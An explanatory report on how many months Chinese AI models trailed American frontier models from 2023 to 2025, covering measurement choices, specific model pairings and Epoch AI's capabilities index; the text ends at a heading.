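# How far Chinese AI models trailed the United States frontier, 2023 to 2025

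## What is compared, and what "months behind" means

From 2023 to 2025, American companies released the most capable AI models, and Chinese companies matched them some months later. Researchers and government testers have estimated the delay at a few months to about a year. Much of that range comes from differences in which test they used, which dates they counted from, and how close two scores had to be to count as a match.

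Four American developers led in this period: OpenAI with its GPT and "o" series models (o1, o3), Google DeepMind with Gemini, Anthropic with Claude, and Elon Musk's xAI with Grok. Their main Chinese counterparts were DeepSeek, the e-commerce group Alibaba with Qwen, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI with Kimi, and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) with GLM. All eight build large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write programs and carry out tasks on a computer.

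Testers compare such models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Any one benchmark covers a narrow range of skills, so some organisations combine many of them. The research group Epoch AI fits a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), to many benchmarks.

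A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available to the public on a given date. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so measuring from the announcement instead of the release adds almost four months to the lag of whichever model later matches it. Companies also use models internally before launching them, and a lag measured from public dates leaves out this head start. The blogger scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's staff had access to a version of its Mythos Preview model six weeks before the launch in April 2026.

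An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Other organisations can host it on their own machines and modify it (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Open-source is a stricter term, which *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) uses only when the training data and code are also available. A closed model is available only through a service run by its developer or a partner.

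The length of the delay matters because arguments about national advantage depend on it. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of a few months in the most advanced AI could prove militarily decisive. How far that applies to China depends on the size of the American lead and whether it grows. The US government also wants to know how far behind China is. According to NIST, the national standards institute, the administration's AI Action Plan directs the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate Chinese frontier models and assess the state of international competition. Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six- to twelve-month lead until Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July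 2026.

### Months and points

The lag is the number of months between one country reaching a level of capability and the other reaching it. The score gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same date. On a chart of scores over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the two countries' lines and the score gap is the vertical distance.

The gap in months and the gap in points can change separately. In an invented example, a follower repeats each of the leader's scores exactly six months later. The leader starts at 100 and gains one point a month in the first year and two points a month in the second. The follower stays six months behind, but the gap in points grows from 6 at the end of the first year to 12 at the end of the second.

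| | Leader's score | Follower's score | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 112 | 106 | 6 points | 6 months |
| Month 24 | 136 | 124 | 12 points | 6 months |

The score gap has doubled from 6 points to 12, but the follower is still six months behind, because the leader now gains more points in six months than it used to. If the gap had stayed at 6 points, the follower would have scored 130 in month 24. The leader passed 130 in month 21, so the lag would have halved to three months. While the leader's pace is steady, the score gap equals the lag multiplied by the leader's gain per month, so a report that "the gap is widening" is hard to interpret without knowing that pace.

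The same thing happens on real scales, sometimes more dramatically. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data on task length, which is how long a human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Mozilla's fit puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, whose task length doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore manage tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 raised to the power 4.4/5.5). When the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open one can handle a task of about 7 hours. If the lag and doubling time both hold, the figures 5.5 months later are 24 hours and about 14, so the gap has grown from about five hours to about ten.

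Points also mean different things on different scales. On the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, and that the best closed model at the time scored nine points higher. CAISI (2026) uses a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on that scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out a day later, scored 800, which gives the American model about twelve times the odds. The 460-point gap can't be meaningfully compared with the nine-point gap. Months are the same unit on every index, which is probably why the public debate uses them.

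### Looking back and looking forward

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2 on 7 May 2024. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, because their ECI scores of 125 and 126 are too close to tell apart statistically.

Those 14 months can be plotted at either date. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, so it assigns the 14 months to May 2024. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, so it assigns them to March 2023. On a chart of the lag over time, the forward-looking definition therefore puts the point 14 months further left. The backward-looking lag could be looked up in May 2024, but the forward-looking lag had to be forecast in March 2023.

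The backward-looking and forward-looking lags agree on a given date only if the delay is holding steady. For Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, scaling01 estimates a backward-looking lag of about five months on the ECI. To estimate the forward-looking lag, he extends the Chinese trend line until it reaches 161, his estimate of Mythos Preview's score. The extended line reaches that score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch, with a 90% band from 8.7 to 14.4 months. The band reflects only uncertainty in the current trend, not the possibility that the trend changes or that 161 is the wrong score.

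Most published figures are backward-looking, because a backward-looking lag needs no forecast. But this lag does not grow on the day the leader leaps ahead, because neither the follower's score nor the date the leader passed that score has changed. For example, Mythos Preview did not change Kimi K3's five-month lag.

Forward-looking records have a different defect: their most recent entries are missing. In data running to December 2025, Epoch AI found no Chinese model that had surpassed o3, by then eight months old. The forward-looking lag for o3 therefore exceeded eight months by an unknown amount. Averaging only the American releases that Chinese developers have already matched leaves out leads like this one and understates the average lag.

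### Three rules for progress that comes in steps

Developers release models every few weeks or months, so the leader's best score rises in steps, and a follower's new score usually falls between two of them. Kimi K3, for example, scored slightly higher on the ECI than OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, and lower than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. No American release had exactly the same score, so an analyst has to decide which date to count the months from.

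One option is to define the lag as D − T, in yaroslavvb's notation, where D is the follower's release date and T is the earliest date on which any of the leader's models matched or beat the follower's score. For Kimi K3, which is compared with GPT-5.4 Pro, this gives 4.4 months. The rule underestimates the lag, because OpenAI must have passed Kimi K3's level some time before GPT-5.4 Pro was ready to release.

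Using the next model below, GPT-5.3-Codex, means counting from February, which gives 5.3 months. This overstates the lag because GPT-5.3-Codex had not yet reached the level in question. The two answers differ by the time between the leader's releases. That was one month in early 2026, so the choice hardly mattered, but the difference can be half a year when the leader goes that long without a better model.

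The third option is to fit a trend line to each country's frontier models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers this method because it favors neither a longer nor a shorter lag and shows whether the lag is growing. However, the result depends on the curve the analyst chooses, and a smooth curve hides sudden changes in either country's progress. For Kimi K3, the trend lines give a lag of 6.1 months, which is outside the range set by the other two rules. The trend estimate describes the general course of Chinese models, and Kimi K3 may well have been ahead of that course.

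CAISI also fits trend lines by least squares and puts DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. The choice of rule makes little difference here, because OpenAI released GPT-5, the American model closest to DeepSeek V4 Pro in performance, a little over eight months before it.

Each of these rules also requires a choice about how often to measure. Epoch AI measures daily. It takes the best Chinese score as of each day and counts the time since the leading American model was last no better, treating scores within one point as equal. This is in effect the next-model-above rule with a small allowance for noise. Between Chinese releases, the measured lag grows by a day every day, and the average includes those waits. An analyst who measures only on the days when Chinese models come out records the lag at its shortest.

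The other decision is what counts as a match, and it can matter more than the choice between the steps above and below. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight with closed models and accepted a match if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of resamplings of the benchmark data. The average lag was four months under this rule, and six when the open model's central estimate had to be strictly higher. The average score gap over the same dates was 8 points. At the pace that scaling01 fits to OpenAI (14.3 points a year) and to Anthropic without Mythos Preview (18.1), 8 points is between five and seven months of progress, which is closer to the six months under the stricter rule than to the four in Epoch's headline.

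The choice of test matters at least as much as any of this. The same author applies the same rules to the same model, Kimi K3, on the Artificial Analysis index and gets a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months from the neighbouring models and 2.9 months from the trend lines.

### China versus the United States, and open versus closed

Many of the published figures measure the gap between open-weight and closed models, not directly the gap between countries. Readers often treat them as measurements of China against the United States. This is somewhat justified, because the two gaps look similar and, as Epoch AI points out, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while the frontier American ones are closed.

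The Chinese and open-weight groups overlap only partly. Alibaba offered its largest models, Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025 and Qwen3-Max that September, only through its own service, so they count as Chinese but not as open-weight. The open-weight group also includes American models, since Meta released the weights of its Llama models and OpenAI released those of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025.

The gap between open and closed models can differ from the gap between China and the United States. Meta, an American company, released the open model Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024. Epoch AI rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September, so for those weeks open models did not trail closed ones. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B matched Llama's ECI score two months after Llama's release. A reader who mistakes a chart of open against closed models for one of China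 against the United States will wrongly conclude that China caught up in the summer of 2024.

The averages also differ. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months from January 2023 to October 2025 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), and that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Some of the difference comes from Llama, an American open-weight model family that narrows only the gap between open and closed models. Some also comes from method, because the 3.5 months is averaged over score levels that open models had already reached, while the seven months is averaged over days.

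By the end of 2026, China had overtaken the United States in open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and the American open-weight model Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. The gap between open and closed models that month therefore mostly measures how far Moonshot trailed, whereas in August 2024 it measured how far Meta trailed.

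## Matching releases one by one

The simplest way to measure the lag is to count the days from when an American company releases a model at a new level of capability until a Chinese company releases one as good. This requires two dates and a judgment that the two models are equally capable, but no trend line or forecast. Most of the disagreement is about that judgment and, less obviously, about which dates to use.

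Two groups have measured the lag between the best-known pairs. Epoch AI uses its ECI scores and one-point allowance for noise. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, ran most of their tests themselves for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They split the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), picked a few benchmarks typical of each, rescaled the results so that the era's best was 100, and averaged them. They compared open models with closed ones, but the open models in this table are all Chinese.

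| American model | Chinese model | Months | Whose test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2, 7 May 2024 | 14 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B, 19 September 2024 | 4.2 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, 26 December 2024 | 7.5 | Cloutier and colleagues |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 4.3 | Epoch AI |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-0528, 28 May 2025 | 8.5 | Cloutier and colleagues |
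| o3, 16 April 2025 | none by mid-December 2025 | more than 8 | Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 | Cloutier and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 | Cloutier and colleagues |

Epoch discusses the time Chinese models took to match only GPT-4 and o3. The table's GPT-4o and o1-preview rows under Epoch's name come from its published scores. Strictly comparing those scores would make DeepSeek-V3 the first Chinese model to match o1-preview, after 3.5 months. But Epoch gives V3's December 2024 version and its March 2025 update a single score, so the table uses R1, which has its own score.

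### From GPT-4 to o3

Chinese models took longest to match GPT-4. The 14-month figure counts DeepSeek-V2 as a match because Epoch allows a one-point shortfall, and DeepSeek-V2 scored slightly lower than GPT-4. The first Chinese model to score higher was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4.

Chinese developers matched GPT-4o much sooner after its release than they had matched GPT-4, but GPT-4o was a smaller advance. OpenAI released it six days after DeepSeek-V2, and Epoch scores it less than three points above GPT-4. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster, not smarter. A developer that has just matched one model will soon match the next if the next is barely better. So the drop in the lag from 14 months to between four and eight does not by itself mean that Chinese developers had sped up.

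Epoch and SemiAnalysis also differ on which Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4o. Epoch's scores put Qwen2.5-72B ahead of GPT-4o in September 2024. On the SemiAnalysis tests, Qwen only came close, and DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4o in December, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. Those tests were school-level maths problems, short programming exercises, trivia and multiple-choice questions. Cloutier and colleagues replaced them for the next era because they had become too easy, and similar scores on an easy test are weak evidence that two strong models are equal.

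OpenAI's o1-preview was an early version of its first reasoning model, a model that works through a problem in a long series of written steps before answering. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days after o1-preview. R1 scored four points higher than o1-preview on Epoch's scale, so the match looks fairly safe by that measure. On the SemiAnalysis tests, which included a maths competition and the very hard expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, R1 was 12.1 points behind at release. DeepSeek did not match o1-preview on those tests until it updated R1 in May 2025, which made the lag twice as long.

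The lag also depends on which OpenAI model R1 is compared with. OpenAI launched the full o1 on 5 December 2024. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 essentially replicated it, with similar results, which would make the lag six weeks. Epoch, however, scores R1 three points below the full o1 and the May update within a point of it, which makes the lag just under six months. Estimates based on R1 and its update therefore range from six weeks to eight and a half months.

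This affects the SemiAnalysis article's claim that the time open models need to catch up has halved from each era to the next. The article uses 8.5 months for the second era and 4.8 for the third, the time Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 took to pass Claude Opus 4.5. If R1 counted as the model that caught up in the second era, that era's figure would be 4.3 months, and there would be no fall between the two. The third era could also reasonably start with GPT-5.2, which outscored Opus 4.5 on the same tests and stayed ahead of open models for six months. In the first era, the model that caught up was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, so that part of the trend isn't about China.

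No Chinese model had matched o3 on Epoch's scale by mid-December 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max came closest, scoring 145.3 to o3's 146.8, half a point outside the one-point allowance. With a two-point allowance, another Alibaba model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, would have counted as a match on 25 July 2025, making the lag 3.3 months from o3's release instead of more than eight.

A Chinese model has almost certainly matched o3 since then. In April 2026 CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about level with GPT-5, which Epoch scores three points above o3. CAISI uses a different scale from Epoch's, so this isn't proof, but it suggests that o3 stayed ahead for between eight months and a year.

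### Kimi K3 and the claim that the gap had closed

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than the latest flagship models of DeepSeek and Z.ai. That week, the newsletter Interconnects listed it as first on Arena's table for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), second on an index run by the testing company Vals AI, and third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios noted that it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 came out in June, in Arena's broader text ranking.

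Some observers concluded that the lag was over or nearly over. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the lag, conventionally estimated at six to eight months, had shrunk to "a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce article *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Interconnects more cautiously put the new figure at perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine.

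The case for "weeks" rested partly on how recent the beaten models were and partly on how Moonshot seemed to have beaten them. Interconnects attributed R1 to a laboratory switching to reasoning models unusually quickly, and K3 to doing well at the ordinary work of scaling up data, algorithms and architecture. K3's success looks easier to repeat. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said distillation could not explain K3's performance, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution agreed. But Axios pointed to Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot had trained on millions of exchanges with American models.

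Price and openness also contributed to the reaction, although neither has anything to do with the lag. Artificial Analysis put K3's average cost per task at $0.95, against $1.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5. A cheap model that companies can run on their own machines threatens American developers' profits even if it is half a year behind. The statement "America's lead is gone" combined a claim about markets with a claim about capability.

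A capability ranking gives the order of the models on one day but doesn't show how far apart they are in time. The third-best model in the world could be three weeks or nine months behind the best. scaling01 estimated the lag at between one and two months on the Artificial Analysis index, counting from neighbouring models, and about five months on the ECI. Fedasiuk's "weeks" is therefore right on one respectable index and wrong on another, and the Interconnects range summarises the two better.

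K3's best result came from Cloutier and colleagues, whose composite puts it above Fable 5. They still preferred Fable for their daily work, saying that Anthropic had built better products around its model and that developers can raise their scores on public benchmarks by training on close imitations of the tasks.

A similar moment had come 18 months earlier, when R1 set off what Amodei described as an explosion of public attention and a fall of about 17% in Nvidia's share price. Then o3 came out, and no Chinese model matched it for the rest of the year. After K3, the United States regained a smaller lead. By December 2026, Raschka counted a lag of 93 days for K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, down from the earlier eight months.

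### What informed people estimated at the time

The lag between a US model and the Chinese model that matches it can be measured only after the match has happened. Until then it can only be estimated, and most early estimates were too long.

In June 2023, three months after GPT-4's release, Toner, Xiao and Ding argued in the Foreign Affairs article *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that American policymakers were overrating China. The three had heard from Chinese researchers that Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 eleven months after the article appeared.

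That does not quite prove the researchers wrong. The article compares Chinese systems of the time with GPT-3, which OpenAI had published in May 2020. If GPT-3 was the fair comparison, the backward-looking lag in June 2023 was about three years, even though the forward-looking lag for GPT-4 was 14 months. Both figures can be correct if Chinese developers were advancing faster than OpenAI had. But other evidence from the same year points to a shorter lag. By November 2023 the Chinese start-up 01.AI had released Yi-34B, which Epoch scores about level with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model it dates to November 2022. Jeffrey Ding, who co-wrote the article, replied "Yeah" when the interviewer in Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* suggested that Chinese models were maybe a year behind.

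Chinese executives were no more optimistic than American analysts. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, said early in 2024 that China was at least two years behind in generative AI. Fortune (2024) repeated his remark that July in a report from a Shanghai AI conference and agreed with it, arguing that Chinese developers were limited to the smaller body of text on China's censored internet. By then DeepSeek-V2 had matched GPT-4, and within three months Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored higher than GPT-4o.

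Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, gave a better number in the same month. In the interview that ChinaTalk translated in *Deepseek*, he said that people often spoke of a gap of one or two years, but that "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation". He also thought China's best developers needed about twice as much computing power as the world's best because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently, making about four times as much in total. Amodei later guessed that the computing power needed to reach a given level was falling about fourfold a year. At that pace, a fourfold disadvantage equals a lag of about one year, the short end of the range Liang quoted. Both fourfold figures are rough guesses, and the calculation leaves out how much computing power each side could buy.

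In his January 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek-V3 came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, the most quoted estimate of the period. He was comparing it mainly with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the estimate is the gap between the two models' training dates. He put Sonnet's training nine to twelve months before the essay and V3's about two months before it, in November and December 2024. Sonnet was released on 20 June 2024 and V3 on 26 December, 6.2 months later.

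He also thought Sonnet was still notably ahead of V3, especially at real-world coding, so even seven to ten months was a minimum. Epoch's index, however, scores V3 well above that version of Sonnet. Amodei had his own reasons for writing, since he runs a competitor of DeepSeek's and was arguing that export controls on chips still worked. Still, his account of R1 has held up. He said reasoning training was so new that small sums bought large gains, which let several companies produce good reasoning models at once, and he expected this to end quickly as spending grew. o3's long run at the top fits that prediction.

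By 2026 official and outside estimates had settled at a little under a year. CAISI's April figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months, within the range of six to twelve months that policymakers had in mind before K3. Informed estimates had thus fallen from two or three years to eight months over three years. The measured lags fell less, from 14 months at the start to under eight by the end of 2024, and have since moved between four months and a year. Some of the apparent catching up came from people correcting earlier estimates that had been too long.

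### A lucky score can stop the clock

Every benchmark score contains some error, and each measured lag ends at the first Chinese score that is high enough. The first model to reach that threshold is more likely than most to have scored above its true ability by chance.

The effect grows with the number of attempts. Suppose an American model sets a level, and five Chinese models are each really two points below it. If the error in each score has a standard deviation of two points, each model has a 16% chance of appearing to reach the level, and there is a 58% chance that at least one will. The measured lag would then probably end before any Chinese model had actually reached the level.

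Luck can also lengthen the measured lag. If the American model's score was too high, a Chinese model has to reach a level that no model had really attained. Testers have generally evaluated more American models than Chinese ones, so there have been more chances for an American model to score too high by luck. Overall, luck could lengthen or shorten the measured lag.

The errors are large compared with the differences between models. Epoch's interval for DeepSeek-V2 runs from 118 to 128. The American frontier rose 21 points in the 25 months from GPT-4 to o3, or about ten points a year, so the interval spans about a year of progress. Errors from the choice of benchmarks probably cancel partly when two models are scored on the same tests, but a difference of a point or less is still weak evidence that one model is better.

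Other models' scores help check whether these results are flukes. A month after DeepSeek-V2's release, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 125.3, also within a point of GPT-4, so excluding V2 would lengthen the 14-month lag only to 15 months. The o3 result is also more reliable than its half-point margin suggests. Between July and December 2025, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek released models that scored between 144.6 and 145.3, all a little below o3. One model might have missed a match because of an unlucky score, but it is much less likely that several models from three companies all did.

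### Which day starts the clock

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, during the almost four months between o3's announcement and its release. R1 nearly tied with o1, which the public could already use, but Epoch scores it seven points below o3, which OpenAI had shown but not released. Much of the disagreement that winter about whether China had caught up was between people who compared models by announcement date and people who compared them by release date.

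Updates to a model cause a similar and sometimes worse problem. Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024. Epoch lists a first version from 24 May and a second from 24 September, and gives both the same score. The first Chinese model to reach that score was DeepSeek-V3, on 26 December. For the same two models on the same test, the lag is 10.3 months from the announcement, 7.1 from the May version and 3.1 from the September version.

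Using a single score for both versions of DeepSeek-V3 causes the same problem. If the March update did better than the original, the December model is counted as matching US models that only the update matched.

DeepSeek also showed its model early, releasing R1-Lite-Preview before R1. In late 2024, ChinaTalk wrote that the preview beat o1 on several reasoning benchmarks. Anyone who measures the o3 gap from OpenAI's announcement should, for consistency, end the o1-preview gap at DeepSeek's preview, which would make that gap shorter than 4.3 months.

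The possible starting dates are further apart for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff began using it on 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April. Cloutier and colleagues count its delay up to the release of Claude Fable in June. When a Chinese model eventually matches it, the lag will be about three and a half months longer if measured from the staff's first use than from Fable's release.

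Which date to use depends on the purpose. A business choosing a model cares about when it can buy one. A government worried about military uses, or about AI speeding up AI research, cares more about when the developer's own staff can first use the model, a date outsiders often learn late or never.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

A broader objection is that release dates hide part of the American lead. American companies may spend longer on safety testing than Chinese ones and may keep their best models for their own use. A Chinese model that matches everything on sale might still be well behind the models OpenAI and Anthropic are running internally. When K3 came out, Axios reported that the two companies were already building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

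Cloutier and colleagues address the point about safety testing, because it could mean that the short waits of 2026 are an illusion. They reply that long delays are not new. GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume, Fable followed 114 days later. Going by these two cases, the delay has fallen by about half, so it cannot explain why Chinese models now seem to catch up faster.

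The lag can still be longer than release dates suggest if American labs wait longer than Chinese labs to release a trained model. Both delays are roughly known in one case. By Amodei's dates, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet two to five months after training it, while DeepSeek released V3 within weeks. His figure of seven to ten months for the lag is therefore about one to four months longer than the 6.2 months between the releases. Release dates probably understate the lag behind GPT-4 by more. DeepSeek-V2 came out 21 months after GPT-4 finished training, although some of that time would have been DeepSeek's own delay.

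The usual answer, which is correct, is that Chinese developers have unreleased models too. Amodei himself wrote that both DeepSeek and the American companies had far more chips than their headline models needed, and sometimes used them to train larger models that were not ready yet. The weekend after K3's release, according to Interconnects, Alibaba announced Qwen 3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model that nobody outside the company could download. It would be unfair to compare K3 with an unreleased GPT-6 but leave out whatever Moonshot was training next.

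This answer shows that both sides have something in reserve, but not that the reserves are equal, and there are reasons to think the American one has been larger. Interconnects describes Chinese laboratories as having far less computing power, which leaves less for large side experiments. It also argues that they first released their models openly because they needed users, attention and feedback. A company that needs those has good reason to release a strong model as soon as it works, while a leader that already has customers can wait. If so, comparing release dates has understated the American lead by roughly one to four months in the one case with usable dates for both sides, and by an unknown amount in the others.

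## The Epoch Capabilities Index and its seven-month average

Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025. The lag ranged from four to 14 months, and American companies made every model that led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in those years. Epoch first combines more than a thousand benchmark results into one score per model, then uses the scores to calculate the lag in months. Choices in both steps can change the result considerably.

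No single benchmark could cover the whole period. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, when the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. GPT-4 and its early Chinese rivals would have scored near zero on a test hard enough for o3. Testers also run different models on different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the research behind the index, draws on 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible.

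### Comparing models that took different tests

School examiners have the same problem. If Ann scores 80% on one exam and Ben scores 60% on another, the percentages alone don't show who is better at the subject. But if pupils who took both exams usually did far worse on Ben's, Ben may well be the stronger pupil.

Item response theory makes this reasoning exact by giving each pupil an ability and each question a difficulty on the same numerical scale. The chance of a right answer depends on the difference between the two. A pupil whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. In the simplest version, the chance is 73% for a pupil one unit above the question's difficulty and 27% for a pupil one unit below it.

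The statistician sees only which answers were right or wrong, and looks for the pupil abilities and question difficulties that best explain them. These have to be estimated together, because how much a right answer shows about a pupil's ability depends on how hard the question was, which is itself judged from how able pupils did on it. This works as long as enough pupils have answered overlapping sets of questions, since each overlap limits the possible values of the other abilities and difficulties.

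Epoch treats AI models as the pupils and whole benchmarks as the questions. Its formula, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Difficulty is the capability at which a model should score 50%. GPT-5 mini, for example, scored 78% on a set of mock maths-competition problems and 19% on the research-level problems of FrontierMath. One capability score, about 142, can account for both results because FrontierMath's difficulty is so much higher.

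A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. WeirdML (unusual machine-learning programming tasks) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two models close to 145, but worse at separating models far above that level, which all score near 100%, or far below it, which all score near zero.

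### How Epoch fits the scale

Ho and colleagues started with every capability and difficulty at zero. A computer then adjusted them, together with the slopes, to minimize the sum of the squared errors between predicted and real scores, plus a small penalty to discourage extreme values. The fit doesn't use the models' release dates, training costs or countries of origin, so any lag between countries comes from the benchmark results rather than an assumption that newer or more expensive models are better.

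The scale's zero and unit have to be chosen, because the benchmark results don't determine them. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The paper sets zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark. This puts GPT-4 at 1.60, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch rescaled the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

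An ECI of 150 therefore means nothing by itself, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, and GPT-5 is not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet just because its score is 15% higher. The number of points between two scores is meaningful, and it can be converted into time. Epoch AI estimates that the best American score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals a little under four weeks of recent progress at the frontier.

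Epoch has since replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch publishes the average of that range as the model's score, with a 90% interval to show its width. The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition. Epoch includes a model only if it has at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, since scores near the extremes are weak evidence of its capability.

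### What one number leaves out

Ho and colleagues tested whether one number per model was enough to explain benchmark scores. The fitted formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. The researchers also compared the capability scores with task length, which is how long a human needs for the tasks a model can do. The capability scores predicted the logarithm of task length with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks with enough data.

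The remaining errors, however, are systematic. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The paper cites an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and maths. If the mix of benchmarks favours maths, as Ho and colleagues think likely, the index may score Claude too low. That would shorten the measured Chinese lag whenever Claude is the best American model.

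The index also departs from item response theory in one respect. The theory uses results on individual questions, but Epoch uses each benchmark's average, because many testers publish nothing else. As a result, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any information. (CAISI uses the same theory for its own scale.)

Epoch acknowledges in its FAQ that developers may also train specifically for well-known benchmarks, which raises a model's ECI above its real capability. To guard against developers publishing only their best results, Epoch runs some tests itself and collects others from independent leaderboards. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, paid for the research and supplied two of the paper's five authors, although Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as Epoch's independent product.

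### From scores to months

With a score for every model, Epoch calculates the national lag in five steps.

1. For each country, list the models that had the country's highest score when they came out.
2. Drop the first model on each list, Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan1-7B from the Chinese start-up Baichuan. The data begin in January 2023, and neither model was likely to have been at the true frontier.
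3. For each day, take the best Chinese score so far.
4. Find the last day on which the best American model was no more than one point above that score, and count the time since then.
5. Average the results over all the days for which both countries have a value.

The fourth step measures each lag from the day an American company releases a model that scores more than one point above the best Chinese model at the time. The lag ends when a Chinese developer comes within one point of that American model, and the next lag starts from the next American model that is still ahead.

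The four-month minimum doesn't quite fit this description. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about six weeks after OpenAI launched o1, which scored three points higher, so the lag that day was about six weeks by the written rule. Counting from the release of o1-preview, which R1 had matched, gives 4.3 months, so Epoch may have done that instead. If so, the seven-month average may also be somewhat higher than the written rule would make it.

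### One day worked through

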